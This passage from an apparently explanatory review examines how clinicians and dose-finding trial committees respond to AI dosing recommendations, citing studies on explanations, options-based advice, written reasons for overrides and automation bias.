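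In dose-finding, displaying an overconfident model's narrow interval could make committee members less likely to question a wrong estimate.

Explanations have had little effect in the dosing experiments. In the 2023 prescribing study, the AI's influence on fluid doses was 85 ml an hour with a list of the factors behind its recommendation and 90 ml an hour without it. Nagendran and colleagues also cite a study of psychiatric drug choices in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor advice. An explanation of a dose-finding model might work better if it gave members something to check, such as the expected and observed DLTs at each dose, but these studies did not test that.

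Sivaraman and colleagues expected less prescriptive advice to leave physicians freer to reason. They randomised physicians to see one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. The shares choosing a top-rated treatment were 56.3%, 47.9% and 42.9%, respectively. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was clearly larger than chance would explain. Some physicians found it frustrating to get several conflicting options.

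An admissible set resembles a list of options, so this result is weak evidence against showing a committee the set without saying which dose the model recommends. It may not apply to admissible sets, because their doses usually run from low to high, while the sepsis options combined two treatments.

### Requiring written reasons

Requiring a written reason could make reviewers think harder and would let others judge the override later. The drug-alert studies suggest that people often treat the requirement as a formality. At the Japanese hospital, doctors had to pick a reason from a list, and nearly all picked "others". In the Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides.

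A committee that makes perhaps ten dose decisions in a trial can write a proper explanation for each. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, suggest categories that could make such records more useful: overrides based on information the model lacks, disagreements about the same information, practical obstacles, conflicts with a protocol, and clinicians' doubts about their own ability to carry out the advice. The scheme comes from employees of a health technology company, who have not yet published a test of it. A dose-finding committee mainly needs to distinguish overrides based on new information from those that react a second time to DLTs already included in the model.

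Singh and colleagues also point out that a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be judging them at all. If a committee has to justify only its refusals, accepting becomes the easier choice, and the rule may encourage the automation bias it is meant to prevent. Asking for a sentence or two of justification for every decision would remove that incentive.
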